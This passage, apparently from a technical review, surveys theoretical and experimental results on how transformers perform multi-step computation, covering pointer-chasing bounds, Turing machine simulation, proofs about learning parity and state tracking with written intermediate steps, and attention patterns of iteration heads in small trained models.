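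The paper proves such bounds using a game called pointer chasing. Each of k players holds part of the input, and every hop leads into the next player's part. In each round, the player who holds a hop's destination speaks before the player who knows where that hop leads. Each round therefore settles only one hop, unless the players send messages long enough to describe much of what they hold. In a one-block model, a round corresponds to one generated token. Every player knows the query, so each only has to announce their part's total contribution to the attention step.

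The bound is weak unless the input is very long. With k = 10 and a million tokens, N/k^6 is 1. With k = 2 it is 15,625, but the theorem doesn't specify the constant that multiplies it. The theorem is best read as describing the case where N grows much faster than k, in which a narrow one-block model can't save even one token by doing two hops at once.

A deeper transformer can do this task with fewer tokens. Sanford and colleagues construct a transformer that makes k hops without writing any intermediate tokens, using ⌊log2 k⌋ + 2 blocks with one narrow head each. The first two blocks find where one hop from each position leads. In the third block, each position looks up the hop stored at its destination, which gives it two hops. The fourth block combines two of these double hops into four, and further blocks continue the doubling, so 16 hops take six blocks.

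They also trained models with two to six blocks on strings of 100 letters from an alphabet of four, with up to 16 hops. The six-block model did well at every number of hops, the five-block model at up to 8, and the four-block model at up to 4. The attention maps looked much like those in the construction. These results suggest that models can learn the doubling through training, at least at this scale.

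These results don't show how many blocks are best when a model can also write tokens, because the lower bound covers only one block with written tokens and the construction uses many blocks without any. Sanford and colleagues leave models with both several blocks and written tokens to future work.

### Why induction heads also take two blocks

An induction head makes a single hop, predicting B after "A, B, …, A". Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that this takes two blocks because the positions of B and the second A initially have no information in common. The first block copies A from the previous position into B's position. The second block can then use that copy to attend from the second A to B's position and retrieve B.

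The iteration head solves the same problem by changing the query in its first block, whereas an induction head changes the key, so that B is labeled with the token before it. The iteration head has to change the query because the EoI comes after the inputs, so their keys can't encode its position. The induction head also needs no arithmetic between its two attention steps. Muşat and colleagues removed the MLPs from their two-block model, and it still learned the task.

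Their explanation has the same gap as the argument about position 7. It shows that a head in the first block can't single out B, but a wide one-block model could copy all the pairs and use a large MLP to select among them. The two-block requirement therefore applies only to narrow models here too.

### Simulating a Turing machine

In every task so far, either the inputs arrive in a fixed order or the model only has to read them. Programs in general also need a memory they can change. The standard model for this is the Turing machine, which has a tape divided into cells, a head (unrelated to attention heads) that is on one cell at a time, and a finite set of internal states. At each step, the machine reads the symbol in the current cell. Depending on that symbol and its internal state, it writes a symbol, moves the head by at most one cell and enters a new state.

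A transformer can simulate a Turing machine by writing one token per step, containing the new state, the symbol written and the movement. No token contains the whole tape, so the model has to reconstruct the part it needs. It reads the current state from the last token and adds up the movements to find the current cell. Then it finds the last step that wrote to that cell to get its symbol. If no step has written to it, the cell still contains its original input symbol or a blank.

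Take a machine that changes "ab" to "cb", running on the input "aab". Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, use this task as their illustration. A simple version of the machine remembers that it has just seen an a, and goes back one cell if a b follows:

| Step | Cell | Last write to the cell | Symbol read | Token written |
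| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | none (input) | a | seen a; write a; right |
| 2 | 1 | none (input) | a | seen a; write a; right |
| 3 | 2 | none (input) | b | go back; write b; left |
| 4 | 1 | step 2 | a | halt; write c; stay |

Before step 4, the movements add up to 1 + 1 - 1 = 1, so the head is on cell 1. The last write to that cell happened at step 2. To output the final tape, the model must find the last write to every cell. For cell 1 that is now step 4, so the result is "acb". If it took the first write instead, it would return the old a.

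This search is harder than the iteration head's, because the relevant step depends on everything the machine has done, and several earlier tokens may match the same cell. The model has to find the most recent match.

### What the constructions assume

Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic gave the basic construction in *Attention is Turing-Complete* (2021), using a transformer with a separate encoder and decoder. Merrill and Sabharwal adapted it to the decoder-only design that language models use now. Both constructions have a fixed number of blocks, however long the computation is, and use hard attention, which puts all the weight on the position with the highest score or divides it equally among tied positions. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, only softmax attention is widely used in practice.

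With a fixed depth, the model needs more numerical precision as the computation gets longer. In the construction by Merrill and Sabharwal, a head finds the current cell by averaging all the movements so far. After a million steps, one movement changes that average by a millionth, so the number of bits has to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. The gaps between attention scores also shrink as the sequence gets longer. Brösamle and Eckstein point out that softmax could imitate hard attention here only if the weights became unrealistically large.

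Their own construction keeps nearly all numbers in the model at -1, 0 or 1 and uses more blocks instead. It writes positions in binary with r bits, which is enough for sequences shorter than 2^r tokens. After every r steps, the model also writes the position of the machine's head in binary. To find the current cell, the model starts from the last recorded head position and adds the movements since then, one block after another. It then finds the last write to that cell by binary search, which takes r blocks. For a context of about a million tokens, r is 20.

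Because the scores in this construction are whole numbers before scaling, the highest is always clearly above the rest, and moderate weights are enough to make softmax sharp. Small errors remain, so an extra MLP after each attention step moves every value within 1/4 of -1, 0 or 1 to exactly that number. These extra MLPs double the number of blocks. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, would be precise enough for contexts of up to about 10^38 tokens. They say that rounding from limited precision can break the earlier constructions on short contexts, even with 32 bits.

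Other constructions make different trade-offs. Li, Liu and colleagues keep depth and precision constant, but they simulate Boolean circuits, and their position codes depend on the problem. The number of parameters therefore grows slightly faster than the number of steps. In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2026), Jiang and colleagues use a single softmax model for computations of any length, but the computation takes exponentially many tokens. Li and Wang, in *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2026), use hard attention to keep depth, width and precision constant, and their construction uses somewhat more tokens than the Turing machine takes steps.

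The table gives the growth rates from Brösamle and Eckstein's comparison, without constant factors. Here t is the number of steps the machine takes on a given input, T is the largest number of steps the model has to support, S is the largest number of tape cells, and ε is a small positive constant.

| Construction | Depth | Width | Bits of precision | Generated tokens | Attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
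| Pérez and colleagues | constant | constant | log T | t | hard |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | constant | constant | log T | t | hard |
| Li, Liu and colleagues | constant | log T | constant | t log t | softmax |
| Jiang and colleagues | constant | constant | T | exponential in t | softmax |
| Li and Wang | constant | constant | constant | t × S^ε | hard |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | log T | log T | log log T | t | softmax |
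| Brösamle and Eckstein, with summaries | log S | log S | log log S | t | softmax |

Many of the earlier papers don't state how much rounding they can tolerate, so some of the precision figures are estimates by Brösamle and Eckstein, who are comparing other people's work with their own. Still, the table shows that general computation has no single required depth. A fixed number of blocks is enough if the numbers get more precise, the vectors get wider or the model writes more tokens. Nobody has shown that the logarithmic depth in the last two rows is necessary, and Brösamle and Eckstein call this an open question.

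The last row describes a model that sometimes writes a summary and then continues from it alone. The summary contains the whole tape, the internal state and the position of the machine's head. Summarizing too often would use most of the model's tokens, while summarizing too rarely would make the context long. Brösamle and Eckstein limit both problems by letting the number of steps between summaries grow with the length of the summary. The size of the model then depends on how much memory the program uses, not on how long it runs.

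### A test on Sudoku

To test whether training results agree with these constructions, Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to imitate a program that solves Sudoku puzzles by trial and error, going back whenever it reaches a dead end. They used about four million especially hard puzzles and trained each model on 20 billion tokens.

Some models wrote summaries and others kept the full record of the search. For the models with summaries, accuracy improved little beyond six blocks (with 512 dimensions and eight heads). Models of the same size without summaries did well on shorter searches, but when Brösamle and Eckstein trained one on searches of up to 16,384 tokens, it began to fail well before that length.

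Theory suggests two possible remedies. The constructions with fixed depth need more precise numbers for longer contexts, while the low-precision construction needs a larger model. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference, but increasing the number of blocks from six to eight solved the problem, and the deeper model did well even on the longest searches.

I take this as mild support for the low-precision theory. Two more blocks also mean more parameters, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of depth from that of overall size. Training the six-block model for longer helped somewhat, which suggests that part of the problem was learning, rather than a hard limit on what six blocks can do. The theorem doesn't establish whether six or eight blocks should be enough in this case.

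With summaries, a model with 12 blocks, trained only on searches of up to 4,096 tokens, solved 99.96% of 10,000 test puzzles. It also solved 92 of the 100 hardest puzzles, which took between one and nine million tokens each. Harder puzzles need longer searches but no more memory, because the board always has 81 cells. The model therefore never needed a longer context than it was trained on. This wouldn't hold for programs whose memory use grows with the difficulty of the problem.

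### Whether more blocks can replace more steps

A fixed number of blocks is not enough in general. Le and colleagues prove that transformers can solve strictly more problems when they can write more tokens. Let r(n) be the number of tokens a model may write on an input of length n, up to a constant factor, where r(n) is at least n and grows reasonably smoothly. For any ε > 0, transformers can solve some problems with r(n)^(1+ε) tokens that they can't solve with r(n). For example, they can solve some problems with n^1.01 tokens that they can't solve with n.

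The theorem compares all transformers with a constant number of blocks, however large. So there are problems that a ten-block model can solve with n^1.01 tokens but a thousand-block model can't solve with n tokens. Here "ten" and "a thousand" stand for suitable constants that don't grow with n. Unlike the limit on computing A5 in one pass, this result doesn't rely on an unproved assumption.

The proof starts from results by Merrill and Sabharwal, who showed that a transformer that writes t tokens can do anything a Turing machine can do in t steps, and that a Turing machine can simulate that transformer in about t² steps. Le and colleagues use the looser bound t³ for convenience. A classical theorem says that Turing machines can solve more problems in t⁹ steps than in t³. So transformers can solve more problems with t⁹ tokens than with t, but this is a very coarse result.

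Le and colleagues sharpen this coarse result by adding meaningless symbols to the input. This padding makes the input longer, so the same number of written tokens counts as a smaller power of the input length. They assume for contradiction that r^(1+ε) tokens are no more powerful than r tokens. They then pad the input, apply the assumption and have the model write the padding itself, which shows that r^(1+2ε) tokens would also be no more powerful than r. Repeating this gives exponents of 1 + 4ε, 1 + 8ε and so on. With ε = 0.01, the exponent passes 9 after ten rounds, which contradicts the coarse result.

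The theorem assumes precision that grows logarithmically and hard attention that averages over ties, so it doesn't directly cover the low-precision softmax models of Brösamle and Eckstein. It also doesn't identify any everyday problem that needs the extra tokens. The k-hop bound concerns a specific task but applies only to one narrow block. Le and colleagues leave open whether a smaller increase, such as a factor of log n, already makes a difference, and whether a similar hierarchy exists below n tokens.

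## What is proved about learning the circuit

Training has to find the iteration head's weights by gradient descent. This method computes how a small change to each weight would affect the error on the training examples, takes a small step that reduces the error, and repeats. If the error barely depends on whether a step leads toward the right solution, gradient descent can fail even though the solution exists.

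Researchers can analyze training mathematically only in simplified settings. They choose the distribution of training examples, freeze parts of the network, and start from convenient weights, usually with attention spread evenly over all positions. These simplifications can make a training result much narrower than the construction it concerns. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) constructs a two-layer transformer that, for any k, predicts the next symbol from what followed earlier occurrences of the last k symbols. Its training proof covers only k = 1 and trains only the position encodings and the attention, with the other parts already close to their best values. *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that gradient descent recovers its hand-built model, but keeps the value weights fixed.

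### Parity with secret positions

Most of the early proofs use a harder version of parity. The input has d bits, but the answer is the parity of only k of them, and the model has to learn which ones from examples. With d = 64 and k = 32, there are about 1.8 × 10^18 possible sets.

Suppose the training data contain only inputs and final answers. If the bits are random, knowing 31 of the 32 secret bits still leaves the answer at 50–50, so a nearly correct set predicts the answer no better than a wrong one. The gradient is therefore almost the same whichever set is correct. Kim and Suzuki, in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, use a known bound on this variation in the gradient. In this example, the variation is less than a billionth of the size of the model's own gradients, so tiny numerical errors can hide it.

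Written intermediate states change this. Kim and Suzuki split the secret bits into pairs and have the model write the parity of each pair, then combine those results in pairs, and so on. This takes k - 1 states, each the parity of two earlier tokens. In the 64-bit example, the first state has only 2,016 possible pairs and the last has 4,371.

If we write the bits as 1 and -1, the product of a state and its two correct inputs is always 1, so over 100,000 examples these products sum to 100,000. For a wrong pair, the products are random signs, and their sum is typically a few hundred in magnitude. These sums appear in the gradient, so a single step at the start of training can move attention to the correct pair.

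In *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024), the transformer instead adds the secret bits one at a time. If bits 1, 2 and 4 count and the input is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, the states are 0, 1, 0. Given the current state, only one input bit is correlated with the next state. The MLP learns this correlation first, then attention moves to that bit, and then the MLP learns how to combine the bit with the state. After training, attention puts all but 1/d^8 of its weight on the right bit.

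The two papers measure the benefit differently:

| Proof | With written states | With the final answer only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kim and Suzuki | slightly more than d² examples, one gradient step | no polynomial number of steps is enough, given exponentially many examples |
| Wen and colleagues | about d examples, up to logarithmic factors | a number of examples exponential in k |

The bounds in the last column apply only to certain ways of learning, since Gaussian elimination can find the secret bits from about d examples. Wen and colleagues assume that training has too little memory to store enough examples. Kim and Suzuki assume that the model learns only from averaged gradients with small worst-case errors. Their bound is very weak when the number of examples is polynomial. With about d^12 examples, it rules out success only within roughly d^(1/4) steps, which is fewer than three steps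 for 64 bits if we ignore constants.

Wen and colleagues' positive result holds only when k lies between d/log^5 d and d/log^4 d. With natural logarithms, even the upper limit is below 1 for a thousand-bit input, so the theorem applies only to very long inputs.

Experiments show the same gap at ordinary sizes. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer model on 30-bit inputs. The number of examples it needed grew exponentially with k when the model did not write out its states, and linearly when it did. Kim and Suzuki trained one-layer models on 100,000 inputs of 64 bits. When the only target was the final answer, the model did no better than chance, and adding layers did not help.

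Writing out the intermediate states was not always enough either. The model succeeded with teacher forcing, in which the training data supply the correct earlier states at every step. When it had to continue from its own states, early mistakes corrupted later states, and accuracy on the final answer stayed at chance. Kim and Suzuki fixed this with a filter that switches off later states until the earlier ones become informative. They prove that, with a few other changes, this version learns one level of pairs per gradient step, so k = 32 takes five steps.

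Both proofs use a one-block transformer and inputs of a fixed length, so the model can learn a fixed address for each step instead of computing one from the position of the EoI. Kim and Suzuki also build the parity rule into a fixed MLP. Wen and colleagues train the MLP and let the current state bypass attention, so their trained model resembles the second block of the iteration head with its addresses memorised.

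### State tracking with named variables

A single pass can compute parity, so these proofs leave open whether training can learn a task that requires written steps. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can. The tasks it covers include tracking a state under arbitrary permutations, which a single pass cannot do for five or more states if TC0 and NC1 differ.

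Each problem is a chain of variables. For example, with addition modulo 6, the input might be `b = a + 2`, `c = b + 5` and `a = 3`. The model writes `b = 5` and then `c = 4`. Every clause takes up a single position, whose vector has five slots:

| Clause | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Slot 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| b = a + 2 | b | +2 | a | | |
| c = b + 5 | c | +5 | b | | |
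| a = 3 | | | | a | 3 |
| b = 5 | | | | b | 5 |

To write `c = 4`, the model attends from `b = 5` to the clause with b in slot 3, which supplies the operation +5 and the new variable c. It must also attend to `b = 5` itself, because this model has no residual connection to carry the current state past the attention step. The MLP then applies +5 to 5.

The model has one block with softmax attention and no position encoding. One block is enough because the last written clause names the variable to look for. Similarly, an iteration head could work with one block if every state token contained its step number. Each clause is also packed into one position, and Huang and colleagues note that a transformer would otherwise need a second layer.

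Training has two stages. In the first, the chains have one step, so both clauses in the context are relevant and uniform attention is good enough. Only the MLP learns in this stage, and it ends up with something close to the lookup table in the hand-built circuit. For addition, one neuron grows for each pair of operation and state, which would be 36 neurons modulo 6. For permutations, one neuron covers all the operations that take a given state to a given new state. With five states, that would be 25 neurons for 600 pairs of operation and state.

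In the second stage, the chains have two steps and training updates only the attention. Huang and colleagues restrict the attention in advance to comparing slot 4 of the current clause with slots 3 and 4 of the others. It still has to learn to match the names in those slots, and it does so because a matching name is the most consistent clue to the correct answer. The model learns to locate the next input by its name instead of its position.

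### Attention concentration

Huang and colleagues measure how well the attention works by the share that misses the two relevant clauses:

ε = 1 - (attention to the next operation) - (attention to the current state)

Attention concentration means that ε is small. For example, if the weights are 0.48 and 0.46, ε is 0.06. The two weights also have to be nearly equal, because the MLP needs both clauses. If they differ too much, the model may apply the right operation to the wrong state.

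A longer problem has more irrelevant clauses, and each takes some attention. The last step has two irrelevant clauses in a two-step problem and 318 in a 160-step problem. If ε is 1% in the short problem and the attention scores stay the same, it rises to about 62% in the long one. If it starts at 0.1%, it rises to only about 14%. A difference in ε that hardly matters during training can therefore determine whether the model works on longer problems.

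For operations like addition, the theorem guarantees that ε falls to the order of d^(-c), where d is now the size of the vocabulary and c is an unspecified constant between 0 and 1. The model then solves problems with up to about d^c steps after training on one and two steps. Unlike in the one-hot iteration head, longer problems use no new position codes, and each variable name has its own vector from the start. Huang and colleagues suggest position encodings as a plausible reason why trained models often fail on longer inputs.

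### How the operations affect longer inputs

The guarantee for addition relies on a property called simple transitivity, meaning exactly one operation takes any given state to any other. In addition modulo 6, for example, only adding 2 takes 3 to 5. Permutations lack this property, since 24 of the 120 permutations of five states take state 3 to state 5. For permutations, Huang and colleagues prove only that the trained model can handle problems twice as long.

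The paper attributes the difference partly to distractors, irrelevant clauses whose operation happens to give the right answer. Attending to a distractor does no harm during training, so the error can reach nearly zero while attention is still spread out. But this can't be the whole explanation, because distractors are about equally common in both tasks. A random permutation of five states is a distractor one time in five, and a random addition modulo 6 is one time in six.

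A more important difference in the proof seems to be how much the operation and the state each contribute to the correct answer. They contribute equally in the MLP trained on addition, but with permutations of n states the operation contributes about n times as much, which makes it harder to keep attention balanced between the two clauses.

The theorem also doesn't prove that models fail on much longer permutation problems. It guarantees that ε falls below 1%, but it doesn't rule out a much smaller value. The evidence for failure comes from experiments in which Huang and colleagues trained one-layer models with two heads on five-step problems, then had them write out every step of longer ones. The model was nearly perfect up to 160 steps on addition modulo 6, but on permutations of five states, accuracy stayed high only up to a small multiple of the training length.

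The attention maps support part of the theory. When Huang and colleagues shuffled the input clauses, attention followed the variable names to their new positions. On problems of 10 and 20 steps, the permutation model attended less to the correct operation, especially late in the chain, while the addition model's attention to it stayed fairly stable. Attention to the current state showed the opposite pattern. The addition model's attention there dropped sharply, but the model remained accurate, so ε alone doesn't predict accuracy. Huang and colleagues conjecture that attention to the operation matters more.

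### Training on the model's own answers

If a model can repeatedly double the length of the problems it solves, it can work up to long ones. In the self-training scheme, a model that has learned two-step problems can already solve four-step problems. It writes answers to these and trains on them until its attention is concentrated again. It can then solve eight-step problems, and so on. Each stage needs new problems, but someone has to supply correct answers only for the first.

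Only the attention changes in the later stages, since the rule for updating the state is the same at every length. Training in the proof uses only the second step of each long problem, because the extra clauses are already present there. After a number of rounds proportional to log d, the model can solve the longest problems the vocabulary allows. The number of variable names limits the length because no variable may appear twice in a chain.

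In the permutation experiment, Huang and colleagues started with correct answers at 5 steps, then used the model's own answers at 10, 20 and 40. The final model was nearly perfect up to 160 steps, about as good as the addition model. This scheme depends on the answers being almost entirely correct at each stage, which the proof guarantees only for the simplified model.

### Rewarding only the final answer

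All the successful methods so far start from correct intermediate states. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own steps and receives a reward only for a correct final answer.

The input describes two separate chains of n points as a shuffled list of links, followed by a starting point. If the chains are 3→7→2→5 and 8→1→6→4 and the start is 7, the model should write 2 and then 5. It stops when it reaches the end of either chain, and its reward is 1 if it has reached the end of the starting point's chain and 0 otherwise. Under the usual complexity assumptions, no transformer of fixed depth can solve this task in one pass for every length.

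The model has one attention layer without softmax or an MLP. Each link is a single token, and the last written point determines which link to look for, so the model again needs no positional information. Ran-Milo and colleagues fix the value weights and train only the attention, which at first treats all points alike. They also assume that the model already moves forward more often than backward. Learning can then be described by how strongly a point attends to the link that leaves it, the link that enters it, and all other links.

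The result depends on how many easy examples the training data contain. If a fixed share of the problems start within a few steps of the end, the model learns to move forward with probability at least 1 - ε, where ε is now the chance of a wrong move, in time proportional to n²/ε². This holds for any starting point, even one much further from the end than the easy examples. The theorem also requires the remaining training problems to be hard, with none of medium difficulty, but Ran-Milo and colleagues think this condition comes from their method of proof.

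If every problem starts at least a fixed fraction of n steps from the end, the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged for a time exponential in n. This is because a long jump to an unrelated point makes both ends equally likely. If the model has a 10% chance of such a jump at each step, it has an 81% chance of avoiding one over two steps, but only a 0.5% chance over fifty. So on long problems the reward is close to a coin flip, whatever the model does at any one step.

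Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this on systems of arithmetic equations, using the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and a smaller-scale setup with a model pretrained on worked solutions to easier problems. They rewarded correct final answers and adherence to an output format. The test problems were all at the hardest level, 15 for the first model and 20 for the second:

| Training problems | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, level 15 | Model pretrained on easier problems, level 20 |
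| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardest level only | 52.9% | 43.15% |
| All levels up to the hardest | 96.2% | 84.77% |
| Levels 1–10 (first model) or 1–17 (second) | 91.6% | 78.68% |

Easy problems help, even when the training data leave out the hardest ones, but training on very easy problems alone did not work. The experiment also provides little evidence about how written steps first arise, because both models had already seen step-by-step text in pretraining.

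### What the iteration head would add

All four main proofs concern a single block, and none requires the model to compute an address from two positions:

| Proof | What identifies the next input | What training has to learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kim and Suzuki | current position | two fixed positions for each state |
| Wen and colleagues | current position | one fixed position for each state, and the update rule |
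| Huang and colleagues | variable name in the last clause | matching names, and the update rule |
| Ran-Milo and colleagues | last written point | a preference for the link that leaves it |

Proofs exist for transformers with several layers, but they concern other circuits. For example, *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) trains layers one after another to compute the parity steps that were previously written out as tokens.

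Written states would make the iteration head's update rule easier to learn, but they don't directly train the model to attend to the right positions. The training data contain s_t, but not the step number t or the position of the EoI. The model has to learn the first head, the subtraction and the second head from errors in the predicted states, and the second head can't receive the right address until the other two work.

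The gradient may still contain useful signal. With inputs of up to 31 tokens, for example, a head at position 32 that always attends to position 1 is right whenever the input has 31 tokens. Training might improve on such partial solutions until the full circuit appears, but these proofs don't show that it does.

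## Attention patterns in small trained models

The training proofs all concern circuits simpler than the iteration head, so only experiments can show whether gradient descent finds the iteration head itself. Cabannes and colleagues trained small transformers on copying, parity and polynomial iteration, then examined which positions the attention heads attended to.

### The training setup

Their standard model has two blocks with one attention head each and a residual stream of 128 dimensions. It adds a learned vector for each token to a learned vector for the token's absolute position. Inputs have 1 to 32 tokens, so the longest full sequence has 67.

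For each length, Cabannes and colleagues drew 1,024 random inputs. They trained for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, in batches of 256 sequences. They used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, with a learning rate of 3 × 10^-4. The paper's experiments took 12,000 hours in total on V100 graphics processors.

The size of the training set is unclear. The paper gives a total of 16 × 1,024 = 16,384 sequences, but 32 lengths with 1,024 sequences each make 32,768. The smaller number would be right if half of the sequences of each length were reserved for testing, or if the maximum length were 16, as it is in a different experiment in the paper. The model gets 64 updates per epoch with 16,384 sequences and 128 with 32,768, so anyone repeating the experiment has to guess how long the training was.

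The test set also overlaps with the training set on short inputs. Cabannes and colleagues note that the overlap shrinks exponentially with length and call it minimal, which is true for long inputs. But there are only 1,024 strings of ten bits, so if the training set contains 1,024 random strings of that length, about 63% of the ten-bit test strings also appear in it. The overlap falls to 3% at 15 bits and 0.1% at 20 bits. Parity results for maximum lengths of ten or less would therefore measure memorization as much as computation. For their larger parity comparison, Cabannes and colleagues instead generated every string of up to about ten bits once and split these strings evenly between training and testing.

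### The two lines in the attention maps

An attention map has one row for each current position and one column for each position it can attend to. In a plot, high weights show up as bright cells. If a model has learned the iteration head, the rows from the EoI onward should look like this:

- In the first block, every row puts its weight in the EoI's column, which makes a vertical line.
- In the second block, row L+t puts its weight in column t. Each row points one column further right than the row above, which makes a diagonal line through the inputs, L places to the left of the main diagonal.

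The published example is a parity model reading a 29-bit input, with the EoI at position 30. In the first block, rows 30 onward attend to column 30, forming a vertical line. In the second, row 30 attends to column 1, row 31 to column 2, and so on to row 58 and column 29, forming a diagonal. Cabannes and colleagues report this pattern in models they trained only on parity or only on copying.

The attention maps hardly changed between inputs of the same length, and the standard deviation of the attention weights across all the data was negligible. The hand-built circuit has the same property. This rules out strategies that choose positions by their content, such as attending only to the 1s in a parity string. One map can therefore represent all inputs of that length, but only for that trained model.

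During training, the model quickly learned to handle short inputs. On longer inputs, accuracy rose in jumps separated by flat stretches. Averaging accuracy over all lengths could hide these jumps. They may occur when parts of the circuit form, but the paper does not study training closely enough to tell.

### The peakiness score

To compare many models, Cabannes and colleagues needed a number instead of a picture. For each state the model writes, they check whether the head puts more than half of its attention on the position that the iteration head would choose. The share of states for which it does is the peakiness score:

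peakiness = (number of t with a_t > 0.5) / L

Here a_t is the weight on the EoI for the first head and on position t for the second. They then average over sequences.

Here is an invented map for the second head on an input of four tokens, with the weight on the predicted position in bold:

| Row (state to write) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
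| 5 (s_1) | 0.02 | **0.90** | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | | | |
| 6 (s_2) | 0.01 | 0.05 | **0.86** | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | | |
| 7 (s_3) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.45 | **0.48** | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | |
| 8 (s_4) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.40 | **0.52** | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Three of the four bold weights exceed 0.5, so the score is 75%. Row 7 fails even though its largest weight is in the right place, and row 8 passes with attention that is barely sharper. The cutoff makes the score easy to read but crude. A head with 0.51 on every predicted position scores 100%, while one with 0.49 on each of them scores 0%.

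The score also depends on knowing in advance where the head should attend. Wen and colleagues use normalised attention entropy, which doesn't require this. It is the entropy of the weights in a row divided by the highest entropy possible for that number of positions, so it is 0 if all the weight is on one position and 1 if the weight is spread equally. In the invented map, it is 0.26 for row 5 and 0.48 for row 7. They take each head's lowest value across all rows, since a head may perform its function at only a few positions. But a low value doesn't show whether the head is focusing on the right token.

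They found that attention entropy fell quickly at about the time accuracy jumped, whether or not the model wrote out its states. In one experiment without written states, four-block models were trained with many passes over the same data to compute the parity of six secret bits out of 20. With 50,000 examples, the loss plateaued while the attention slowly sharpened, and then accuracy jumped to 100%. With a million examples, the attention stayed spread out and the model never learned the task. The timing suggests that focused attention matters for parity, but it doesn't show whether the focus caused the jump in accuracy or resulted from it.

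Wen and colleagues also published an attention map from a one-block, one-head model trained to write out the parity of 20 secret bits out of 40. In each row, attention falls mainly on the secret bit needed to compute the next state. The input length is fixed, so no head has to locate the end of the input. The maps of Cabannes and colleagues have a vertical line because their input lengths vary.

### Depth, width and written states

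The main comparison uses the polynomial task, with the rule sx + 1 modulo 11. Cabannes and colleagues trained three kinds of model: two blocks with written states, two blocks that had to give the final state directly, and one block with written states. They varied the number of dimensions and the maximum input length, and later repeated the comparison on parity with 5,000 epochs instead of 1,000. The results are heat maps, so only the broad pattern is certain:

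| Model | Polynomial task | Parity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two blocks, written states | Best, but accuracy falls in small dimensions | Worse than direct answers at dimension 32 with inputs of up to 32 bits |
| Two blocks, direct answer | Worse | Better in that case, but tends to overfit in large models with long inputs |
| One block, written states | Worse | Learns to write correct states |

They call the polynomial results unequivocal in favour of written states and two blocks. This is good evidence that the combination helps on this task, but it doesn't show that the other two models can't do it. One block can in principle compute the answer by copying all the inputs and using a large lookup table. For inputs of up to 32 tokens, that table needs about 60,400 neurons on the polynomial task and 2,080 on parity, compared with 703 and 568 in the two-block circuit. A trained network doesn't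 have to use lookup tables, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but they are consistent with one block succeeding on parity and struggling on the polynomial task.

On the polynomial task, above-chance accuracy on direct answers doesn't prove that the model has followed the whole sequence, because an input of 0 resets the state to 1 whatever came before. If each of the eleven inputs is equally likely, about 95% of 32-token inputs contain at least one 0, and about a quarter have one in the last three tokens. A model that only works through the last three tokens would get that quarter right and guess on the rest.

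*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) uses the same kind of task and finds that how much information about earlier states a model can discard depends on the modulus. The models have three blocks with two heads each. They produce a fixed number of vectors (six in the standard setup), feeding each one back in as the next input, and then answer without writing out any states. The standard modulus is 50. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 leaves only five possible results, so most differences between earlier states disappear. With a prime modulus, only multiplying by 0 removes differences in this way.

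With composite moduli such as 50, the models formed the intermediate states on short problems, but on problems with at least four updates Liang and Pan could reliably find only the last one or two states. With prime moduli, accuracy dropped sharply and even those states disappeared from the fed-back vectors. Liang and Pan got similar results on a task without arithmetic, where they could set the share of updates that merge states. Modulo 11, which Cabannes and colleagues used, is somewhere in between, since ten of the eleven inputs preserve every difference between states and the eleventh erases them all. The advantage of written states might well be different with another modulus.

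### Why parity gives a different answer

On parity with inputs of up to 32 bits, models of dimension 32 do better when they answer directly than when they write out the intermediate states. Cabannes and colleagues attribute this to position subtraction, which is hard to learn in so few dimensions. To write out the states, a model has to find the right input for 528 combinations of end-of-input (EoI) position and current position. A model that answers directly can add up the bits, which is easier because the sum of 32 bits has only 33 possible values and the model just has to sort them into odd and even.

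This result doesn't contradict the proofs that parity is hard to learn from final answers alone, because those proofs concern parity over a secret set of positions. Here the parity is over all the bits, so the model doesn't have to find out which positions matter. The training data also include very short inputs, which may help the model begin to learn.

The advantage of direct answers does not last as models get larger. With more dimensions and long inputs, models that answered directly tended to fit the training data without doing well on new strings, while models that wrote out their states generalised better. Cabannes and colleagues call this observation anecdotal, but it agrees with the earlier finding by Liu and colleagues that shallow parity models fail on strings with an unusual number of 1s.

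The one-block result on parity means that writing correct states is not evidence that a model has an iteration head. Cabannes and colleagues conclude that the one-block model must use a fundamentally different circuit, but they don't identify it.

### Other circuits with two or more blocks

Two-block models don't always learn the iteration head either. On the polynomial task, the first head almost always learned to attend to the EoI. The exceptions were models trained only on very short inputs. These models may use a different method for each input length. The second head varied much more, especially in small dimensions.

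Some of these second heads attended only to every other input position. Cabannes and colleagues suggest how this could work. At the input positions, the first head has no EoI to look for, so it can copy the previous token instead. Position 2 then holds both x_1 and x_2, and position 4 holds both x_3 and x_4. The second head needs to visit only the even positions:

| State to write | Iteration head attends to | Alternative attends to | Input it takes from there |
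| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s_1 | position 1 | position 2 | previous token, x_1 |
| s_2 | position 2 | position 2 | current token, x_2 |
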